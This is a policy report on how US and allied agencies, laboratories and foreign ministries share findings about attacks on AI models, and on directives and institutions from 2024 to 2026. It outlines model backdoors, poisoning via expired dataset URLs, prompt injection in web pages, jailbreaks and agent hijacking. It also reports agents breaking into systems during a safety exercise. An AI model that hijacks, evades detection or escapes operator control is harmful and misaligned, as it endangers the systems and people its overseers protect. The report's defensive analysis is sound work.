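TrojAI shared its findings mainly by publishing them. Anyone, including researchers IARPA did not fund, could download the training models or submit a detector. Outside participation was lower than Reese and colleagues had hoped, though researchers abroad did use the datasets. Foreign ministries and hostile services could use them too.

The programme also produced some direct evidence that pooling work helps. When the testers combined detectors, combinations from several teams did better than those from a single team, although the gains were less consistent on the models that NIST had held back. A laboratory and an agency that have each built a detector may therefore benefit from running both on a suspect model.

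Many suppliers start with a public model and fine-tune it. Knowing which model a supplier started with can help a laboratory as much as a better detector. The laboratory can subtract the original parameters from the new ones and examine only the changes, which Reese and colleagues found made detection much easier. An embassy might be able to get the original model's name by asking the supplier, without any secret source.

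It is harder to tell whether the intelligence agencies themselves use the results. IARPA paid for detectors that the agencies might need, and NIST and Sandia helped measure how good they were, but the public record does not show whether the published research reaches the agencies' purchasing offices. The final report's discussion of the programme's effect on government is mostly about dangers and precautions, and it names no agency that has run a TrojAI detector on a model it meant to buy.

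### NSA's security centre

In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, announced an AI Security Center that would bring together the agency's existing AI security work. He promised that it would work closely with companies, national laboratories, universities, intelligence and defence bodies, and "select foreign partners" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). NSA says the centre's goal is to defend the nation's AI through collaboration that draws on intelligence.

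The centre is part of NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which the agency created in 2020 to work with outsiders. The fullest public description is in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of NSA's technical journal, The Next Wave. The centre's staff come from NSA's cybersecurity and research directorates, supplemented by researchers at national laboratories and other government-funded research centres.

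It is mainly responsible for the companies that supply the military and for national security systems, which include weapons, spacecraft and any network that carries classified information. These systems would include the State Department's classified networks, but may not include a visa system or public chatbot without classified information, even though outsiders can reach it much more easily.

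The centre shares information through the AI Threats Information Exchange, which brings companies, universities and government bodies together to discuss current and expected threats. A company knows how it built its model and can see suspicious activity on its own servers. When NSA learns of an attack through intelligence, it can warn the company and suggest what to change before the attack comes. The centre also intends to issue quick advisories and, over a longer period, to publish advice on good practice.

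The centre sorted threats into six categories to give the discussions a common vocabulary. Four concern attacks on American AI and two concern hostile uses of AI, such as fabricated video. The scheme is more detailed than NSA's slogan about systems "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". For instance, it groups backdoors with insider tampering under the management and integrity of models, and puts poisoned data in a separate category. A prompt injection can count as making a model do or reveal the wrong thing, depending on its effect, so someone who searches NSA's material for one kind of attack may have to look in two places.

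The Next Wave illustrates the centre's work with a story set in 2027. A hostile group obtains a copy of the AI system that guards a military base's network and begins the kind of boiling-frog attack that the working group described in 2020. The NSA intercepts fragments of the plan but doesn't at first know which product is the target. When new intelligence identifies the product, a threat analyst at the centre calls in a team of government staff, contractors, allied experts and a security-cleared employee of the manufacturer. The team reproduces the attack and works out how to remove the poisoned data. The manufacturer updates its customers before the group strikes.

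This story is fictional, so it is evidence only of how NSA would like the process to work, but it shows how much the centre would need to have in place beforehand. In the story, NSA already has a relationship with the manufacturer, one of the manufacturer's employees has a clearance, and the team can get the product to test. If the supplier were a small foreign company with none of these ties, the analyst might know about the attack but have no one to contact.

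The centre is publicly known to have done less than it planned. It has helped write public guidance, some of it jointly with allied governments. The Next Wave's account, from about a year after the centre opened, describes it as about to use NSA's knowledge of threats to protect its partners, but gives no real case of a warning passing through the exchange. Such cases may have happened anyway, since NSA would have good reasons to keep them secret.

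### Joint work by NSA and the laboratories

NSA and the national laboratories do research together and publish some of it. In one project described in The Next Wave, researchers from NSA, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University trained a model to distinguish human-written text from AI-generated text. Intelligence analysts need to make this distinction when they are trying to identify an author.

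In another project, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and several research bodies that work for the intelligence agencies built a prototype that finds documents relevant to an analyst's question and has a language model summarise them. They paid particular attention to showing the source of each piece of information.

These projects are good evidence that intelligence staff and laboratory scientists can work on the same software and agree on what to publish. Neither project is mainly about attacks on machine learning, but both systems could be attacked. A propagandist might evade the detector by rewording generated text until it is classified as human writing. If the document finder read web pages, someone could plant instructions in one for the language model to follow. The teams that built the systems would probably be good at testing them against such attacks, but this would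 be extra work and take more of their time.

TrojAI is therefore the stronger public example for this subject, because Sandia's staff worked directly on backdoors there. But it was a research programme with a fixed end, so a laboratory that discovers a new attack today needs to share it through a body that still meets.

### TRAINS and CAISI's role as hub

TRAINS is the closest American arrangement to a standing body of this kind. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced it on 20 November 2024 and has chaired it since. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other initial members included NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute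 Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

The taskforce's members agreed to contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests, and assess risks and red-team models together. Their subjects range from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional weapons, with an emphasis on what an advanced model could help somebody do. When PNNL (2024) announced that it had joined, it named a psychologist and the head of its generative AI programme as its representatives. The psychologist, Jessica Baweja, expected the taskforce to evaluate models before release and find out whether people could use them for harm.

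Whether a model will help with a weapon is a different question from whether an attacker can deceive a model that the government already uses, but the two overlap. To answer the first, testers have to try to get past the model's safeguards. If they succeed, they have found a jailbreak, and a ministry whose chatbot runs on the same model would want to know. But TRAINS may have little reason to look at a face-recognition network at a border, which doesn't give advice on weapons. Evasion and backdoors in specialised models could therefore get less attention than jailbreaks.

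In March 2026, NIST described CAISI as the "central hub" for model testing among federal agencies. CAISI is well placed for this because it has access to models that other agencies don't. Under its memoranda of understanding, it can examine companies' models before and after release, and the companies waive terms of service that would forbid jailbreaking. CAISI can then share the results with the companies in confidence. It also has research agreements with organisations including RAND and Carnegie Mellon, and more than 290 organisations take part through a consortium.

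According to the same March 2026 slides, TRAINS aims to distribute findings to "key partners" in the government's national security community for use in their own work. This is the clearest official commitment to the kind of sharing that laboratories and agencies need. NIST does not name any finding that TRAINS has distributed, any recipient or any decision that changed as a result. CAISI has shown that it can produce material worth distributing, since it released the software from its agent-hijacking tests for anyone to run. But that public release is not evidence that TRAINS passes on anything more sensitive.

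Membership has grown, but it is hard to tell by how much. The March 2026 list has six entries: CAISI, Homeland Security, Energy, the Pentagon, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. A May update reports more than ten participating agencies but doesn't name the new ones. Some of the difference may be due to how members are counted, because a department and an agency inside it can be listed as one entry or two. NSA is the only intelligence agency on either published list, although the Energy Department could bring in its own intelligence office.

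The State Department is not on the November 2024 list or the March 2026 one. It may be among the unnamed agencies that had joined by May, or it could receive findings as a "key partner" without being a member. Neither has been publicly confirmed.

NSA's centre and CAISI both have coordinating roles, which are fairly clearly divided on paper. NSA concentrates on threats to military and classified systems and can draw on its own intelligence, while CAISI tests commercial models for the wider government. NSA's seat on TRAINS connects the two, so if Sandia found a backdoor in a commercial model, it could tell both of them there. But if a consulate was about to start using that model, someone would still have to think to tell the State Department. CISA might do so as part of its work protecting civilian agencies, or NSA might send a classified report to the department's intelligence bureau.

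## What do foreign ministries and allied governments contribute?

If the State Department heard about a backdoor in a commercial model, it would have to consider other governments that may have bought the same model, as well as its own consulates. A foreign ministry can warn a partner government, negotiate terms for exchanging findings with it, report what its posts abroad observe, and share information about attacks on its own systems. Allied agencies and laboratories also deal with each other directly, often without diplomats.

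### What a foreign ministry can do

Intelligence agencies can warn their close partners abroad without a ministry's help. An embassy is more useful when the office at risk is outside those partnerships, such as a migration agency in a country that exchanges little intelligence with Washington. Diplomats can find the official who runs the system, deliver the warning and bring back questions. The official will want to know which version of the model is affected, how to test it and what to do if it fails, and few embassies have anyone who can answer. According to Axios' *Codebook*, the State Department often brings a company's expert to meetings where it trades cyber threat intelligence with allies. For a warning about a model, a scientist from a national laboratory might be a better choice, since the company may sell a competing product.

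Before governments regularly share information on attacks, someone has to negotiate the terms. These would cover who may see a finding, including whether contractors may, and what a foreign laboratory may do with a copy of a suspect model. The terms would also have to fit each country's rules on releasing secrets to foreigners. American law already treats this as diplomatic work. The chapter of the US Code reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Information Security and Cyber Diplomacy* covers allies' collaboration with the United States on cybersecurity, including information sharing. The US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) also relies on diplomacy, partnerships and information sharing to encourage long-term investment in security. Both documents concern cybersecurity in general. Terms written for software flaws would suit models badly if they required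 secrecy until a patch is available.

By combining reports from its posts abroad, a ministry can find a pattern that no single post would notice. As an invented example, suppose a face-matching model normally makes one wrong match in 1,000 checks and each consulate runs 2,000 checks a month, so each should expect two wrong matches. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k wrong matches is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, so chance alone produces five or more in about 5% of months. A consulate that found five would have little reason to worry. But if ten consulates each found five in the same month, the ministry would have 50 wrong matches where it expected 20, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million months. A faulty batch of cameras could have the same effect as an attack, so the ministry would still need a laboratory to examine the photographs.

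At the State Department, the Bureau of Emerging Threats might be the natural place to collect reports of attacks on machine learning systems. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists five offices in the bureau, including one for cybersecurity and one for threat assessment. The bureau's AI work seems to deal mainly with how adversaries use the technology. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* describes the bureau's concern as the "weaponization" of advanced technology by Iran and others. A consular officer who suspects that visa applicants are fooling a model has a different kind of problem and may not think to report it there.

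The ministry can also share information about attacks on its own systems, some of it automatically. Public and private bodies, potentially including the State Department, voluntarily send CISA cyber threat information in real time through its Automated Indicator Sharing service. The service uses the STIX format, which is well suited to details such as the internet address behind a series of hijacking attempts.

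A photograph that fooled a visa system would be much harder to share this way, because the face is both personal information and the main evidence of the attack. CISA wants information directly related to threats and uses AI to detect personal information submitted with it. The State Department has not publicly reported using the service to share information about an attack on a model.

State Department staff would also have to notice an attack before they could share information about it. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, examined data from 16 embassies and consular locations, as well as department-wide systems, when it reviewed how the department detects and responds to cyber incidents. An attack on a model could begin at any post and leave nothing unusual in the security logs, because the computer would work normally and only the model's answer would be wrong.

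### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain has put its foreign ministry into the same research partnership as its signals intelligence agency and its defence laboratory. A senior minister announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists these partners:

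- the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology
- the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of it
- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute
- the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast
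- Plexal, a consultancy that also provides workspace for technology companies

Plexal gives the same list. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* leaves out Dstl and the AI Safety Institute, so they may be less central to the partnership than the others. The partnership still has a broader membership than TRAINS, whose published lists do not include the State Department. But the Foreign Office's membership does not prove that its staff see GCHQ's intelligence or the laboratory's unpublished results.

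The money, £8.2 million according to LASR (2024), came from the Integrated Security Fund, a government fund for national security work. At an assumed £150,000 a year per researcher, including equipment and overheads, this would pay for about 18 researchers for three years. The government described the funding as an initial round and invited companies to add to it. Company money would allow more research, but it could make LASR's members less willing to publish a weakness in a sponsor's model.

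British officials want LASR to work with other countries, but the public commitments are modest. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Turing Institute will work with academics in Britain and "close allied nations". The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists stronger international partnerships among the lab's aims, along with new products and commercial use of the research. An allied university could evidently join a project, but neither document contains a promise to warn an allied ministry about a model it uses.

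LASR's partners describe their plans in more detail than their findings. They have not publicly identified a case in which GCHQ detected an attack, a LASR researcher reproduced it and the Foreign Office told an ally about it. Such a case would probably be secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that LASR doesn't work this way. The trade site Telecoms.com also remarked, in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, that the AI Safety Institute seemed to cover much of the same ground. The Institute's work on attacks, including its work on CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, is better documented than LASR's.

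### Guidance that allied agencies issue together

Allied cyber agencies most often share what they know about these attacks by publishing joint guidance. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, and agencies from 16 other countries, including Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, endorsed it. The document covers security during design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. It also introduces adversarial machine learning, with prompt injection and data poisoning as examples.

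Later documents are more specific and usually come from fewer countries. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is for organisations that run models someone else has built, as most foreign ministries do. The NSA's AI Security Center wrote it with other American agencies and those of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The document recommends checking digital signatures and file fingerprints to confirm where a model came from and that nobody has altered it since. These checks would reveal tampering during delivery, but not a backdoor that the supplier had trained into the model before signing it.

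*AI Data Security*, issued in May 2025 by American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, deals with poisoning at length. It describes an attack on public image datasets that are published only as lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address and put a different picture there, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will train on it. In December 2025 a larger group, including Germany and the Netherlands, issued advice on AI in the systems that control physical equipment, such as power plants.

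A diplomat can give any of these documents to any government without asking for clearance, and a small ministry can turn them into questions for a supplier. The documents leave out current incidents and the intelligence behind the advice. A reader can learn that suppliers sometimes plant backdoors, but not that a hostile service is targeting a particular supplier this month. In the invented visa example, general guidance could not have replaced the agency's secret report, because the guidance would have left the probability of a backdoor at 1%.

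Published joint guidance also shows little about how much the agencies tell each other in private. They may have discussed real cases while drafting it and then left them out, or they may have worked entirely from published research.

### The network of government AI institutes

The government institutes that test AI models formed their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

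One of its joint tests, led by Singapore's institute, covered jailbreaks. Members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into these languages and sorted them into five categories, one of which tested resistance to jailbreaks. Human annotators and a language model both judged the answers.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the language model as a judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm. This finding is useful to foreign ministries, which deal with the public in many languages. An embassy in India that wanted a chatbot to answer visa questions in Telugu could not rely on a jailbreak test done in English. It would also need people who read Telugu to check at least some of the results.

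The named participants did not include the United States, so CAISI may have had little part in this work. A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber abilities, but the testers mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

The network therefore helps its members measure attacks in comparable ways, which makes foreign results easier to trust. Its published work covers tests that members planned together on models they chose, rather than warnings. The closest known case to a shared warning involves two members, Britain and the United States, whose institutes both received the full set of attacks from the Gray Swan contest.

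### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The published terms are very short. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House announced the same channel and dialogue but used "SI" in place of "AI", according to the Khaleej Times article *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

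The agreement came out of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI during economic consultations shortly before the summit. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese one. So even when two governments negotiate an exchange, their foreign ministries may not be in charge.

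The published text doesn't answer most of the practical questions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo and the Brookings Institution researchers Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson suggest some answers. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a media account tied to China's state broadcaster, suggests others in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

| Question | Published terms | Proposals |
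|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | No definition | Triolo: an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Chan: serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts a hospital |
| Who is at each end? | No office named | Triolo: technical staff at AI safety institutes or new regulators. Sisson: the two leaders, if nuclear command systems are affected |
| How quickly must a government report? | No deadline | Yuyuan Tantian: an agreed deadline |
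| What must it report? | No list | Yuyuan Tantian: agreed contents, and consequences for a side that fails to report |

An attack on a model may not count as an incident. Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If a criminal group hijacked an American company's agent and sent it into a Chinese hospital's network, it would be an accident for the company and a deliberate attack by the group. If someone secretly poisoned a dataset that both countries use, neither description would fit well. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would treat even a stolen model as an incident.

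The two governments have talked since September, but they have not announced any use of the channel for a real incident. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns the use of weapons, not the reporting of attacks, and it was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI,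 but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The Taiwanese report gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue.

### Should a government tell a rival about an attack?

The best argument for the channel is that a victim may mistake an accident for an attack by a government. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia could easily ask what had happened. But if agents reached sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, points out Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack.

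Hijacking makes this problem worse, because a third party could choose the target. A group that wanted to set the two countries against each other could hijack an American agent and direct it at a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers. A quick call from American officials might prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call. The officials might have to hand over logs or the text that hijacked the agent to be believed, and that text might work on other agents.

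Such an exchange could also benefit one side more than the other. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on the American model Claude Opus 4.5 often transferred to other models, while those that worked on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not transfer to Opus. If newer models follow the same pattern, an American report that included the attack method would give China attacks that work widely, while a Chinese report might contain little that worked on the strongest American models. China would also learn more about attacks on its own models, which could help its defenders as well as its spies.

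American officials may also hesitate because they see some Chinese models as a threat in themselves. Bessent called them "dangerous", said attackers were using them, and described America's technological lead as the best defence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the September summit's results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thought talking could still build confidence.

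The two governments could avoid part of the problem by reporting the event but not the method. A first message could say that an agent had escaped its operator's control, which addresses it was using, when it started and whether the company had stopped it. The other government could then block those addresses and would have some reason not to retaliate, without learning how anyone had hijacked the agent. For a poisoned public dataset, a government could name the file to avoid, but a capable laboratory would probably then find the poison.

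Each government can report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo argues that both would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects the channel's survival to depend on how well each side protects the sensitive information it receives.

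## What did the American directives of 2026 change?

The main American directives of 2026 do not meet Triolo's condition for the channel with China, which is that large AI companies must first report serious incidents to their own government. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is mostly about using AI to find and fix software flaws. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he signed on 5 June, is about AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Both give orders to federal agencies but let companies choose whether to cooperate. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to advise him on the risks of AI and how far the government should regulate it.

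Both directives bind agency heads because they come from the president, but the work depends on available funding, and nobody can enforce them in court. A ministry or laboratory that never received a promised warning would have to complain to the White House.

### What NSPM-11 requires agencies to share

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the 2024 memorandum on the same subject. Its addressees include the secretaries of state and energy, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads ODNI, and the director of the CIA. The order most relevant to attacks on models requires only the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and NSA (through its AI Security Center) to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. It specifically mentions malicious distillation, a form of extraction in which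 an attacker trains a new model on another model's answers.

The agencies had to develop the partnerships within 120 days, but the memorandum does not specify what a partnership must involve. It "may include" sharing threat intelligence, red-teaming together, vetting staff, doing joint research or improving protection for data centres. An agency could therefore comply by helping a company vet its employees, without exchanging any information about attacks.

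The agencies are even less obliged to tell each other what they learn from companies. They must "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies when practicable, which should stop two agencies from making conflicting requests to the same firm. But if a company told the NSA about a new jailbreak, this clause would not require the NSA to tell Sandia.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline, and this may never become public, because the memorandum doesn't require the agencies to announce the partnerships. NSA's centre exchanged information with companies before June, so the agencies could have met much of the requirement by extending existing relationships.

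Another clause requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that AI systems should be reliable and robust. A supplier might therefore hesitate to tell an agency about a string of successful attacks on its model, because the agency could treat them as grounds for ending the contract. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing, so a company that would otherwise lose its contract could still provide warnings.

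The clearest duty to share within the government concerns data and models. By the same October date, the DNI, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and NSA had to start joint exchanges that staff on several separate secure networks could use. A laboratory scientist and an intelligence analyst might then get the same model without a special agreement. However, the exchanges are meant for applications that the agencies have in common, and the memorandum does not mention using them for warnings. A poisoned dataset from one agency could also spread through the exchanges into models at several others. The agencies could help prevent this by attaching test results and a history of known attacks to each model.

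Two further orders with the same deadline could make findings easier to compare. One requires a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices for all national security bodies. The other requires the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the DNI to submit standard methods for testing AI. For backdoor detectors, such a standard could require laboratories to report false positive and false negative rates as well as the AUC. The White House reviews the strategy and the methods before publication, and some of the methods may stay classified.

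The memorandum gives the State Department one specific task: the secretary of state must write a strategy for sharing with allies, "as appropriate", the DNI's findings on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The DNI must give priority to collecting and analysing this information. The strategy could cover a warning that a foreign supplier's models have backdoors. It would be less suited to sharing a criminal group's method for hijacking American AI agents, because the DNI's task concerns foreign technology and policies. The strategy has no deadline, and the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the State Department about attacks on the models it uses.

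NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from failures of AI systems, and includes "adversarial attacks" among the causes. This definition would be a good basis for a duty to report attacks, but the term "AI incident response" does not appear again in the public text. The definition has no practical effect unless the term is used in the classified annex, which was due by 3 September.

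### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and required it to consult the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, twelve days late. Companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

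Gold Eagle works together with an older system for reporting flaws, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center ran VINCE for CISA from 2020. On 17 September 2026 CISA opened a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it runs itself, as French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A report goes through roughly these steps:

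1. Someone who has found a flaw submits a report. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* for the older system asks for the product, the version, a technical description and, if possible, a demonstration of the attack. The sender may use a pseudonym. After 17 November 2026, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has to use VINCE-NT.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and removes duplicates, which are likely when many people scan the same program with similar AI tools.
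3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.
4. Analysts and the vendor study the flaw and prepare a fix. A White House official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described a team of government and industry engineers who decide which flaws to fix first.
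5. CISA may arrange time for users to install the fix before publication. CISA, the vendor and the finder then aim to disclose the flaw simultaneously. If the vendor does not respond, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows the agency to publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even without a patch.

Official accounts differ on the order of the early steps. An editor at Carnegie Mellon said VINCE takes in the reports and then sorts them with AI, while CISA says Gold Eagle is an additional channel that does the first sorting for VINCE. Either way, a person still has to coordinate with the vendor after the automated steps.

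### Does Gold Eagle accept attacks on models?

Gold Eagle's founders designed it for ordinary software flaws, especially the many that people now find with AI. The executive order refers to "software vulnerabilities" and patches. The White House's launch announcement (2026) likewise described a system for finding and patching cyber vulnerabilities, and did not mention poisoning, backdoors or any other attack on a model. CISA uses "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" to mean that AI helped to find the flaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI partly as an "emerging attack vector", which is a means of attack rather than a target.

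CISA has not published a promise to accept reports of attacks on models, but it might be able to accept some. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes a law that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A face-recognition network is software, and a border check is a security control, so a backdoor that lets a particular traveller through arguably qualifies. A jailbreak is a less clear case, because a chatbot's refusal to discuss a subject may not count as a security control.

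The routine should handle an attack on a product with numbered versions, such as the prompt injection flaw in GitLab, fairly easily, but it would suit attacks on models themselves poorly. The older VINCE form accepts one file of up to 10 MB, while a fairly small image network, with 25 million parameters at four bytes each, takes up about 100 MB. A laboratory would have to arrange another way to send a suspect network, which the form allows. The form also has no separate field for how often an attack works. If a model's owner ignored CISA, publication after 45 days could reveal an attack that nobody knew how to stop.

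A national laboratory that found a backdoor in a government model would therefore probably do better to report it through TRAINS or directly to NSA. Gold Eagle would be more useful for flaws in the software around the model, such as a program that gives an AI agent access to more files than it needs.

### Can the clearinghouse cope?

Security specialists doubted that Gold Eagle could handle even the software flaws it was designed for. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. Even a small shortage can cause such delays. If 500 reports a week needed human attention and the analysts could handle 400, the backlog after half a year would be 2,600 reports, and a new one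 would wait six and a half weeks. Attacks on models would lengthen the wait, since someone would have to run each attack many times to measure its success rate. CISA has since taken over the system and may have inherited the shortage.

She also warned that keeping records of unpatched flaws in a single place would attract hostile governments. The Treasury, she said, lacked the trust that the CERT Coordination Center had built with researchers and vendors over decades, and lacked CISA's working relationships with them. The Treasury's role makes some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws. But Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of spreading awareness of vulnerabilities, and he wanted the government to restaff CISA instead.

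The critics saw some value in the idea. Moussouris thought Gold Eagle could realistically stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, of the security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Intelligence agencies could help by identifying the kinds of system that hostile services want to break into, so that engineers fix those first. The order gives the NSA a consulting role but doesn't name the DNI, the State Department or the Energy Department. Gold Eagle depends on a 2015 information-sharing law that was due to expire in September 2026.

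### Early access to new models

The executive order also provides for a voluntary scheme that may reveal more about models than Gold Eagle does. The Treasury, the Pentagon through NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA had until 1 August to design it. Developers can ask whether a model they are building has hacking abilities strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides, using classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

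The tests measure what the model could do to other computers. The testers could use the same access to look for jailbreaks or try to hijack an agent built on the model, but the order doesn't call for this. It also doesn't require them to warn the rest of the government about what they find. It mentions sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. If the NSA discovered that a model was easy to hijack, those terms might prevent it from telling a consulate that planned to use the model, unless the developer had agreed beforehand.

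The order is firmer about conventional defences, giving CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance on defending civilian federal systems. The State Department has to follow such directives on its unclassified networks, which could include visa systems. The directives could protect the computers that run a model, but securing those computers would not stop a backdoored model from working as its supplier intended.

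### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and appointed the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it. The Associated Press report *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026) also lists as members Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and two external participants, former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

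The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The force can recommend but not create a duty to share information.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The areas are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models. Attacks on models could fall under the first or third. Clayton told CNBC that the meeting also set out how to make sure AI companies carry out the voluntary accord they signed at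 the White House in September.

The most important part of the charter for this subject may be its instruction that the force consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Companies see many jailbreaks that no government office would notice, so such a law could give agencies and laboratories much better information. It would also need a sensible threshold for reporting. If a company recorded 10,000 attempts a day, requiring it to report only successful ones would reduce the number of daily reports to 50, assuming the 0.5% success rate seen against Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent-hijacking contest. Many of those 50 would probably be variations on the same method.

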